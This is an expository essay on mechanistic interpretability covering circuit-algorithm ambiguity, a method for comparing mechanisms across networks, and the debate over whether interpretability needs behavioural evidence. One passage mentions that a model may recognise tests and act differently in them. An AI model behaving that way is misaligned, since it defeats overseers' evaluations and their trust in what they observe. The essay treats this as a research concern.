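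Finding the parts of a model that produce an answer doesn't settle how to describe what they do. A state that holds 2x on the way to 6x could result from doubling x or from adding x to itself. Swapping that state between runs can't, alone, distinguish the two descriptions, because both predict the same outputs. The problem is general. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) cites a 2025 result by Méloux and colleagues that the relation between algorithms and circuits is many-to-many. Different circuits can carry out one algorithm, as networks with equal scores had already suggested, and one circuit can fit several algorithms. This holds whether researchers start from a candidate algorithm and look for it in the network or start from a circuit and try to interpret it.

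Sun and Toneva propose a way to tell whether two models work in the same way without describing how either works. They make variants of each model by altering parts that don't affect its behaviour on the task. They check whether a model's internal states resemble those of its own variant more closely than those of the other model. If the two models share a method, the model's own variant should be closer about half the time. The score is 1 − |s/n − 1|, where n is the number of rounds, each with two comparisons, and s is the number of comparisons in which the model's own variant is closer. It is 1 if the comparisons split evenly and 0 if the model's own variant is always closer.

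They tested this on a task with known answers, deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six programs for it, four that sort the list and two that count, and built 100 networks from each. All 600 networks were at least 96% accurate. Networks built from different sorting programs had an average score of 0.43 with each other, but only 0.01 with networks built from counting programs. Their internal states therefore separated the two groups, which accuracy would not have done. The algorithms inside ordinary trained models aren't known in advance, so when Sun and Toneva compared models from the GPT-2 and Pythia families, they had to check the results against circuits that other researchers had already interpreted.

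Researchers also name circuits after the behaviour they produce. As Millière and Buckner explain, philosophers of science define a mechanism as an organised set of parts that produces some phenomenon, and for a neural network the phenomenon is its behaviour on a task. Researchers call something an addition circuit because it produces the answers to addition prompts. If the model had recalled those answers instead of calculating them, the same procedure would have found the parts responsible for recall, and a researcher who had not ruled out recall might have called those parts an addition circuit.

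### The argument that interpretability needs behaviour

Friedman and Duede (2026) build a broader argument on this kind of dependence in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*. They criticise the method of looking for beliefs, desires and intentions in language models by listing what such a state does and then searching for an internal state that does it. For a belief, the list might require that the state is usually accurate, fits with other beliefs, occurs across many subjects and guides what the model does.

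Their main objection is that a state could meet all these conditions without being a belief. Philosophers distinguish believing something from accepting it, which means treating it as true for some practical purpose. A lawyer may accept that her client is innocent while preparing the defence, whatever she believes. Like belief, acceptance guides action and has to be fairly coherent, but it changes with what is at stake, while belief changes with the evidence. Telling them apart requires varying the stakes and the evidence to see which one changes the state. A probe trained to separate true sentences from false ones can't do this. It may not even be detecting truth, since "widely believed by experts" would fit most of the same sentences.

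Friedman and Duede draw a parallel with neuroscience. Weakly electric fish sense their surroundings with electric fields, and researchers had studied their responses by applying signals to the whole body, until they watched the fish catch prey and realised that prey produce narrow, local signals. When they applied signals of that kind, they discovered a filtering mechanism they had missed. Friedman and Duede conclude that research on language models should also start from behaviour in varied conditions, including different prompts, tools and conversation histories. They recommend severe tests, which a model would almost certainly fail if it lacked the capability being tested. They accept that work on internal mechanisms can be valuable, but not that it is the main part of understanding these models.

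The argument is convincing against probes used alone but less so against interventions, and it doesn't rule out varying the stakes while recording the internal state. If the state changed with the stakes while the evidence stayed the same, that would count towards acceptance. Friedman and Duede themselves describe the present methods as inadequate "at least currently, if not necessarily".

Behaviour can be uninformative in ways that more varied tests don't fix. At the tested delay, only internal recordings could distinguish He, Wu and colleagues' recurrent network from their chain. A more practical worry is that a model may recognise tests and behave differently in them. Adding test conditions won't help if the model recognises those too, but an internal sign of recognition might. Friedman and Duede say their approach has to deal with such strategic behaviour. They also quote Goldstein and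 Levinstein, two philosophers who defend the internal approach. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that behavioural evidence is more limited for language models than for people, but that "we have perfect internal access" to the models. Friedman and Duede answer that even perfect access may be neither necessary nor sufficient. That may well be true, but it is equally true of behavioural evidence. Researchers studying the fish, for example, needed behaviour to know what to look for, and still had to look inside to find the filter.

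### Using each kind of evidence to check the other

Behaviour can put strict limits on what is inside a model. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, consider two models that give every token the same score for every input. Their last hidden layers, h and h′, must then be related by

h′ = Ah + b,

where A is an invertible matrix and b a fixed list of numbers. This assumes that the two layers are the same size and that neither has redundant dimensions. The reason is that the scores are a linear function of the last layer, so one can work backwards from the scores to the layer. For the two networks that multiply by 2 and 3 in opposite orders, for example, the hidden values differ only by a factor of 1.5. Anything that a linear probe can read from the last layer of one model, a matching probe can read from the other. The theorem doesn't cover earlier layers, and identical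 scores are a much stronger condition than identical text.

An account of a mechanism can predict behaviour that nobody has tested. Suppose a model adds by combining a rough estimate of the sum with a separately computed last digit. If its estimate for 36 + 59 is 88 rather than 92, its answer will be 85, the nearest number ending in 5, which is exactly ten too low. A model that uses carrying but sometimes omits the carry will also be wrong by ten, but always too low and only in sums that need a carry. Answers that are ten too high, or answers of 47 or 67 to 23 + 34, would therefore support the two-pathway account. A tester can look for them in a few thousand outputs. If most of the model's mistakes were in the last digit instead, the account would need another source of error to explain them.

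With access to the activations, the tester can copy only the rough estimate from a run on 46 + 59 into a run on 36 + 59. The answer should change from 95 to 105. If the tester copies only the last-digit pathway from a run on 37 + 59, the answer should become 96. If either swap gives something else, the researchers have mislabelled a pathway or missed part of the mechanism. Outsiders can rarely make these swaps on commercial models, though they can count the mistakes of almost any of them.
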